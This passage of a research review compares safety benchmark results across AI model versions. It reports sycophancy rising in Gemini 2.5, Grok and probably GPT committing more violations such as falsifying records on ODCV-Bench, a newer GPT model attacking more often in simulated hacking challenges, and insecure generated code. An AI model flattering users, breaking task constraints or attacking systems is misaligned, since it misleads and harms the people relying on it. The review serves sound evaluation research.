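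| Rabanser and colleagues | Reliability of agents | Two robustness measures | Small reliability gains, fewer violations | Rate for reliability, direction for violations |
| Keough | Sycophancy | Answers with extra instructions | Worse in Gemini 2.5, then recovered | Direction |

The studies measure things that have little in common, such as resisting flattery, refusing to falsify records and removing line breaks from user input, and a developer can improve one without changing the others. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) reviewed 373 studies of evaluation and safety but did not combine their results into an average effect, partly because the benchmarks, kinds of attack and judges differed too much.

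Two tests can show opposite safety trends for the same pair of models. From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, harm fell from 67% to 60% in V3AST-Bench. But in the AI Security Institute's simulated hacking challenges, the newer model attacked more often, perhaps because practical barriers had stopped the older one. V3AST-Bench may reduce this effect by excluding tasks whose harmless version a model can't complete. Differences between the tasks could also explain the opposite results.

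Claude Opus's results on two tests seem to conflict because one test was already saturated. On V3AST-Bench, harm fell by more than half between versions 4.6 and 4.8. On ODCV-Bench, violations went from 1.3% to zero between versions 4.5 and 4.7, which is not a detectable change because there were almost no failures left to remove.

The trends a study reports also depend on which model families and dates it covers. *Smarter, but Not Safer*, an earlier study that used the same programming tasks as Santos de Moura and colleagues, found that the security gap narrowed for GPT and Claude but not for Llama, its only open family. This apparent divide between closed and open models did not hold in the later study, where all five open families narrowed the gap and Google, a closed developer, had the widest one left. Dates matter for sycophancy, which worsened in Gemini models up to version 2.5 and then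 improved, so a study that ended at that version would have reported the opposite trend from one that began there.

### Which claims of divergence hold

The evidence that safety fell is strongest for Grok on ODCV-Bench and Gemini 2.5 on sycophancy. Grok 4.20 committed violations more often than Grok 4.1, whichever scale is used. The Gemini finding rests partly on an average of ratings from 1 to 5, which is weaker evidence, but the share of requests for praise that Gemini challenged also fell sharply. GPT probably regressed on ODCV-Bench too, but this is less certain. These declines are divergences only if capability rose between the same two versions. That is likely for successive releases, but neither study shows it for these pairs.

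There is also evidence that safety rose along with capability. In the programming study, newer flagship models from Google and OpenAI produced both working code and secure code more often than older ones. The V3AST-Bench results show safety gains that are hard to explain by inability, but they don't show how much capability improved.

The claims about lagging progress are weaker. Google's security gap is unchanged by one measure but improves when insecure programs are counted as a share of working ones. The finding that reliability grows slowly depends on the formulas used to score it. The claim that Gemini made no net progress against sycophancy is based on not finding a difference between generations. Without extra instructions, average sycophancy rose by 0.11 from generation 2.0 to 3.0. After a rough correction for repeated prompts, that result is compatible with anything from a slight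 improvement to a rise about half as large as the one in generation 2.5.
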